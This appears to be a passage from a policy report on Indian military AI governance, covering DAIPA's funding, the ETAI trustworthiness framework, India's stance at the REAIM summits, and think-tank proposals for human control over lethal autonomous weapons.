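Outsiders cannot tell which complaint about the funding is right without spending figures. If DAIPA used its full allocation every year, ELP was correct that the agency needed more. If DAIPA returned much of the money, a larger grant would have achieved little until the agency had the staff and procedures to spend it.

### Funding after the first five years

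The order's term ended in March 2024, if counted in financial years from April 2019. No extension of either funding line has been found, nor has any statement that the funding lapsed. Newer funding for military technology has come through other channels, which cover AI along with other subjects.

DRDO has received an extra Rs 500 crore for "deep-tech and cutting-edge projects", according to The Tribune's *Ensure full use of funds*. The article lists AI among DRDO's focus areas, along with quantum technologies, military cyber technologies and compound semiconductors. Bhattacharjya (2025), in *Defence R&D*, reports that the ministry has also set up "a future warfare fund" within the armed forces. How much of either will go to AI is unclear.

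In March 2026 the defence committee recommended a separate budget head, or named line in the accounts, for "Critical & Latest Technology". This would let Parliament track its funding from estimate to expenditure. The Takshashila Institution regards the proposal as new because the only separate head the committee had mentioned in earlier years was for the Technology Development Fund. That fund gives small companies and start-ups grants of Rs 10 to 50 crore per project.

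The proposed budget head would be only a partial remedy for military AI. ANI's *Parliamentary panel on Defence recommends separate budget head* (2026) links it to research on critical technologies, particularly glide missiles. A single line covering missiles, jet engines, drones and AI would still not show AI's share unless the ministry broke it down. The committee reported after the 2026–27 budget was published, so the new head could appear in the next annual budget at the earliest.

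The largest sum reported for a single defence AI project is Rs 300 crore, or three years of DAIPA's allocation, but it is also the least certain. In April 2026 the Economic Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Sarvam and other Indian start-ups were in "advanced talks" with the defence ministry about a centre of excellence worth that amount. According to Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026), the centre would train models on Indian data, terrain and climate for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support. The article gives no details of how the ministry and the companies would share the cost.

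Six months later Sarvam signed its agreement with IDS headquarters. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding under which all three services would use the same underlying models. Such memorandums usually set terms for cooperation and leave payment to later contracts. No price for the agreement or official confirmation of the centre has emerged, so the Rs 300 crore should not yet count as committed money.

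### AI spending in other defence budgets

Defenders of the government can fairly reply that the order was never meant to cover all of India's military AI spending. Bhatt's August 2022 answer, published by the Press Information Bureau, lists three DRDO laboratories that work on AI and related technologies, AI groups in all DRDO system laboratories, and research grants to universities and companies. The DPSUs also have their own AI projects, and the services commission work from start-ups through the Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX) programme.

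These budgets are far larger than the order's. In 2026–27 DRDO has Rs 29,100 crore, of which Rs 7,851 crore is for research and development projects. The Standing Committee on Defence also lists Rs 1,963 crore for industry, start-ups and academia, which is a quarter of the project money and appears to be part of it. That one-year amount is almost as much as the order promised over five years. If a tenth of DRDO's project money went to AI, that would be nearly twice the order's annual total.

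The services also pay for DRDO projects out of their own budgets. A DRDO representative told the committee that the Air Force was contributing Rs 10,000 crore of the Rs 19,000 crore for a new airborne early-warning aircraft, and that the services covered 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of several other projects. This money is "not reflected in the budget" of DRDO. The same could be true of AI, so adding up the AI projects in DRDO's own accounts might miss a large part of the spending.

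The same spending could also be counted twice. Suppose the Army pays a DRDO laboratory Rs 40 crore for image-recognition software. The Army could count the payment towards its Rs 100 crore under the order, and DRDO could report the project as part of its own AI work. Adding the two figures would give Rs 80 crore, although only Rs 40 crore was spent.

The reply therefore shows that the order's figures do not measure India's whole military AI effort, so Mohan's percentage is wrong for that reason as well as for its arithmetic. It answers the complaint about DAIPA's share less well. DAIPA's Rs 100 crore was supposed to pay for shared work, such as cleaning the Army's maintenance records and building a test range that all three services can use. A DRDO laboratory does not do that work when it adds AI to a missile.

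## Safety, reliability and ethics in the order and after it

DAIPA's money was supposed to pay for test ranges and clean data, which also help to determine whether a military AI system is safe to use. The 2019 order made the council (DAIC) responsible for reviewing safety and ethics but listed neither among DAIPA's duties. In October 2024, the ETAI Framework addressed these subjects more fully, with official guidelines for judging whether the armed forces can trust an AI system. Critics mostly accept its principles but complain that nobody has to follow them.

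### What the terms mean for a military system

Suppose a program labels vehicles near a border as military or civilian from drone pictures. Engineers train it on images from the Rajasthan desert, and the Army then uses it in the mountains of Ladakh, where snow changes how vehicles and the ground look. Reliability is whether the program still labels vehicles correctly there. Safety concerns the harm that follows an error, which depends on whether the program flags uncertain labels and whether a person checks the picture before anyone fires. Security concerns errors that an enemy causes deliberately, for instance with misleading paint. Ethics covers whether the Army should use the program for this purpose at all, and who is responsible for a wrong strike.

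Madhavan and Sahu explain why such failures are likely. Current systems are good at specific tasks but adapt badly to conditions outside their training data, and armies rarely have data on every terrain, type of weather and combat situation. The example is plausible because, according to reports they cite, the Indian Army has used more than 140 AI systems on India's borders with China and Pakistan to identify and classify targets.

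A modest fall in accuracy can greatly increase the number of false alerts. Suppose the program correctly labels 95 per cent of both kinds of vehicle in the desert, and 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. For every 1,000 vehicles, it raises 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so 72 per cent of its alerts are wrong. If accuracy drops to 80 per cent in the snow, it raises 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so 92 per cent are wrong.

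Some soldiers may respond by ignoring the alerts, including the real ones, while others may trust the label and stop looking at the picture. According to a 2026 paper from the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS) in New Delhi, India's rush to develop its own systems carries this kind of risk if developers focus on technical capability and neglect the design work that reduces operator bias.

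### The ethics clause and its limits

The order from India's Ministry of Defence requires the council to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI. The council's duty on misuse covers "social and technology misuse". The order defines none of these terms. Misuse could mean an enemy's disinformation, a supplier's resale of military data or a soldier's use of a surveillance tool on his neighbours, and each would need a different policy.

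The word "usage" suggests a review of systems already in service, after engineers have chosen the data and the ministry has paid for the work. The council's named members are the minister, military commanders and senior officials. None is appointed as a military lawyer or safety engineer, although the unnamed outside experts could include one. The order also sets "high quality and speedy adoption" as an aim of the council's meetings, which could conflict with delaying a system for more tests.

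DAIPA deals with projects while engineers can still change them easily, but none of its ten duties mentions safety or ethics. It could cover them through its power to set standards for development and delivery, its work on operating procedures or its review of "high quality delivery". It must also take whatever steps the order requires, which arguably include supplying the council with material for an ethics review. DAIPA can therefore demand safety tests, but it isn't explicitly required to.

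In the border program, DAIPA could release money once the software reached 95 per cent accuracy on desert images, because no rule requires a milestone for snow. It could then record the project as on time and within budget. Nobody has an explicit duty to tell the council about the missing test, so the council might learn of the problem only after a failure in the field. The officials responsible for deadlines would also decide how much testing was enough.

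There is a case for giving the safety duty to the council, because a defence minister can stop a dangerous system in all three services, while an agency under the Department of Defence Production would struggle to overrule a service chief. But the minister needs someone below to run the tests and report bad results. Sujan Chinoy of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a think tank funded by the defence ministry, argued at a security forum in China that states should set norms for military AI at the research and planning stages (Business Standard, *Global norms for military AI needed before battlefield deployment*, 2026). He was talking about international norms, but the same reasoning supports giving DAIPA its own safety duty.

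The task force's report is unpublished, so its treatment of safety is unknown. In July 2018 one of its members, Reddy, wrote that autonomous weapons might breach international humanitarian law, the rules that limit the harm armies may do in war.

### India's absence from the summit declarations

The main criticism of India's policy on military AI ethics comes from Shimona Mohan's 2024 chapter, which finds the country's priorities for military AI unclear. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had published principles for responsible AI in 2021, but for civilian use. Mohan cites the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in February 2023. About 80 governments attended and about 60 signed a call to action, but India did not sign and gave no reason.

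Mohan suggests that India had conflicting priorities, that its diplomacy was fragmented, or that it put its own security ahead of the majority's view, as it did when it refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She also notes that India and Russia were among only five states that voted in a United Nations committee in 2023 against a resolution expressing concern about lethal autonomous weapons.

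India's position at the summits has apparently changed little. More than 60 countries endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. No report of an Indian endorsement has surfaced. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed a list of 20 principles. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including Pakistan but not India.

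India's absence from the signatories in 2026 is weaker evidence than its absence in 2023. A large majority, including the United States, signed in 2023. In 2026 the United States and China did not sign either, and neither did most of the countries at the summit.

MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* gives the fullest defence of India's caution about a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). India regards such a treaty as premature, because the technology is still changing and a treaty could "stigmatize" it. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours and distrusts agreements that favour countries already ahead. It also argues that the law should judge a weapon by its effects, and that autonomy might improve targeting and spare civilians. India would accept a voluntary declaration based on eleven principles that a UN expert group agreed in 2019, under which humans remain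 responsible for the use of force.

This explains India's opposition to a treaty much better than it explains India's absence from A Coruña, where the text was also voluntary. The 20 principles cover human responsibility, chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. India may dislike that they also encourage states to share information about national oversight, but this applies only "where consistent with national security".

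A more plausible reason India has not joined the summit declarations is that it prefers UN forums. MP-IDSA wants India to resist treaties on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement under which the expert group meets. India also co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

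Mohan's contrast between civilian and military policy still holds, though less sharply. Two weeks after A Coruña, India hosted a general AI summit at which 86 countries endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. India is more willing to endorse shared principles in its civilian diplomacy, but the terms it accepts there are hardly stricter.

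### The ETAI Framework

The Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the chairman of DRDO, Samir V. Kamat, launched the framework on 17 October 2024. The Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory, developed it. The Statesman reported that Kamat said AI systems had to be reliable and robust to avoid mission failures and unintended consequences. Chauhan stressed that they must also withstand enemy attacks.

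ETAI has two parts. The framework sets criteria for judging a system, and the guidelines list measures for developers and evaluators to apply throughout development. No public text of either part has surfaced, so outsiders know the five principles but not the tests or pass marks behind them. Applied to the border program, the principles might lead an evaluator to ask:

| ETAI principle | Question about the border program |
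|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Does it still work in snow, fog and poor light? |
| Safety and security | Does it fail harmlessly, and can an enemy fool it? |
| Transparency | Can an operator see why it raised an alert? |
| Fairness | Does it wrongly flag one community's vehicles more than another's? |
| Privacy | Who may keep and search pictures of border residents? |

MP-IDSA calls the framework "a welcome step" and describes its method as risk-based, which generally means evaluators examine a system more strictly when its failure could do more harm. A monitor for tired drivers would need fewer tests than a program that selects targets. Public accounts do not explain how ETAI ranks risks or who does the ranking.

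MP-IDSA also credits ETAI with keeping a human in the loop and ensuring compliance with humanitarian law throughout a system's life. It cites only the ministry's press release, and ETAI's five principles don't include human oversight or humanitarian law. The guidelines may cover both, but until the ministry publishes them, this part of the praise is hard to accept.

ETAI answers part of Mohan's criticism, because the military now has its own stated principles. An Indian delegate cited the framework at the UN in October 2026 as evidence of national safeguards. But eight months after the launch, the defence ministry told a parliamentary committee that India still needed standards for testing and evaluating military AI, a need that the framework's five principles and list of measures had evidently not met.

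### Whether the framework binds anyone

No public account of ETAI mentions a penalty or a requirement that systems pass it before the forces buy them. Gowri describes ETAI as a structured set of criteria, but her complaint that India's defence AI governance lacks legislation applies here too. She writes that organisations can ignore the rules without consequences, but gives no example of one that has.

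The law firm JSA finds that India's policies lack legal enforceability, and reports that experts recommend a Defence AI Regulatory Authority. An independent regulator could refuse a system regardless of DAIPA's deadlines. But it would need access to classified designs and test results, which the services might resist, and it would add to an already crowded set of bodies.

The ministry could make ETAI binding without a new law. Gowri notes that the ministry's purchasing rulebook, the Defence Acquisition Procedure, has explicitly covered AI projects since a revision in April 2024. That revision came six months before ETAI, so it could not have required compliance, but a later amendment or an individual contract could. The Department of Defence Production also oversees a Directorate of Standardisation, which sets common requirements for the forces. The same department leads DAIPA, which could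 use its own power over standards to require an ETAI assessment before it releases a project's next payment, though no evidence has emerged that it does.

Such a requirement would be especially useful for the models that Sarvam is due to supply to all three services, because an error in a shared model could affect every service at once. Ikigai Law's *Defence Dispatch* (2026) raises the question of who controls the use of the most advanced AI once it enters military systems. A contract could settle that question, which none of ETAI's five principles obviously does.

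### Autonomous weapons in the study and the policy

In January 2025 a senior defence official described a pilot study of lethal autonomous weapons that the ministry had commissioned and carried out with MP-IDSA. According to The Hindu's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*, the study raises questions about control, accountability and ethical use, and identifies a gap between India's ambitions and what its defence industry can currently build.

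The official, Samir Kumar Sinha, said India should develop AI capabilities to preserve its strategic autonomy, help shape international rules, and prepare its forces for conflicts involving such weapons. None of these reasons concerned the safety of India's own weapons, though Sinha added that military AI must follow clear norms that minimise risk. He was speaking at a seminar that the defence and foreign ministries held jointly. MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives the programme, which included a panel on legal, technical and humanitarian challenges and a restricted session on the third day.

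By March 2026, Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff had drawn up an AI policy for all three services. Manu Pubby reported in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (2026) for the Economic Times that the policy "formally embraces" lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis. It also calls for "meaningful human oversight".

Madhavan and Sahu distinguish three degrees of human involvement: a person makes every final decision (in the loop), the machine acts while a person supervises and can step in (on the loop), or the machine acts alone (out of the loop). The policy's phrase about "oversight" could fit either of the first two. But an autonomous weapon, by the usual definition, selects and attacks targets without a person's approval, so the policy seems to allow supervision in place of approval, at least for some weapons.

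Supervision can become nominal when machines act quickly. If one officer supervises a swarm of 40 drones and each proposes a target within the same minute, the officer has an average of 1.5 seconds for each decision.

Senior officers have been asking for more than this. A month before Pubby's report, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal told an AI summit that human judgment, moral responsibility and command authority must remain paramount, according to Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount* (2026). He also wanted the forces to institutionalise human control, according to the headline of Deccan Herald's *Institutionalise human control for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Shivane (2026), also a lieutenant general, argues for a human in the loop because humans are accountable in war, and because autonomy without oversight has already led to attacks on friendly forces and civilian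 property. The services' policy may contain this stricter standard, but the quoted phrase does not commit them to it.

### What the think tanks propose

The Takshashila Institution's 2024 survey explains how military AI can fail but sets aside legal and moral questions. It names no Indian safeguard, although it appeared two months after ETAI. That omission is weak evidence of neglect, since the survey covers AI in many countries and was not meant to assess India's rules.

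Carnegie India has written mainly about diplomacy. MP-IDSA cites a February 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay by Tejas Bharadwaj and Charukeshi Bhatt for India's preference for a voluntary declaration. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which the Carnegie Endowment published that August, lists weapons with some autonomy that may already have been used in Ukraine, Libya and the Middle East. Both came out before ETAI, so neither can be used to judge it.

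Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) is far more specific. It describes India as "on the fence" and objects to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers only machines that attack entirely on their own. A state can avoid that definition by having a person press the final button, even if that person knows little about the target. Takshashila would count such weapons as autonomous and make human control a condition of using them.

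The paper also proposes limits on where and how long these weapons may operate. A drone that can circle for hours would not be allowed to choose when to attack, because the scene may change between launch and strike. Land systems would need an operator to confirm targets and recognise surrender. Autonomous weapons would have no role in nuclear strikes. Drone swarms count as high risk, so a person would have to control every step from identifying a target to striking it. India would seek a binding treaty only after states had widely adopted these principles.

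The scheme is inconsistent on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The paper places them in its "unacceptable risk" category but assumes that states will use them and sets rules for their use. It would be clearer to prohibit weapons that no person can stop and regulate the rest. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS* (2026) also calls for India to lead on rules, but by building a consensus with like-minded countries.

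Gowri and Takshashila disagree about how much autonomy military AI should eventually have. Gowri describes a gradual move from human approval to supervision and finally, once there is enough confidence in a system, to full automation. She considers human approval essential in the first stage and wants repeated checks after deployment to catch faults and situations missing from the original data. Takshashila fears an "autonomy cascade", in which militaries automate one task after another until nobody is supervising the ones that matter. The border program shows the difficulty with Gowri's approach, because years of good results in the desert would build confidence in it without showing how it performs in snow. The Army would need records of the program's errors in each kind of terrain before reducing human control, but in 2025 the ministry still listed the logging and monitoring of deployed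 systems among its plans.
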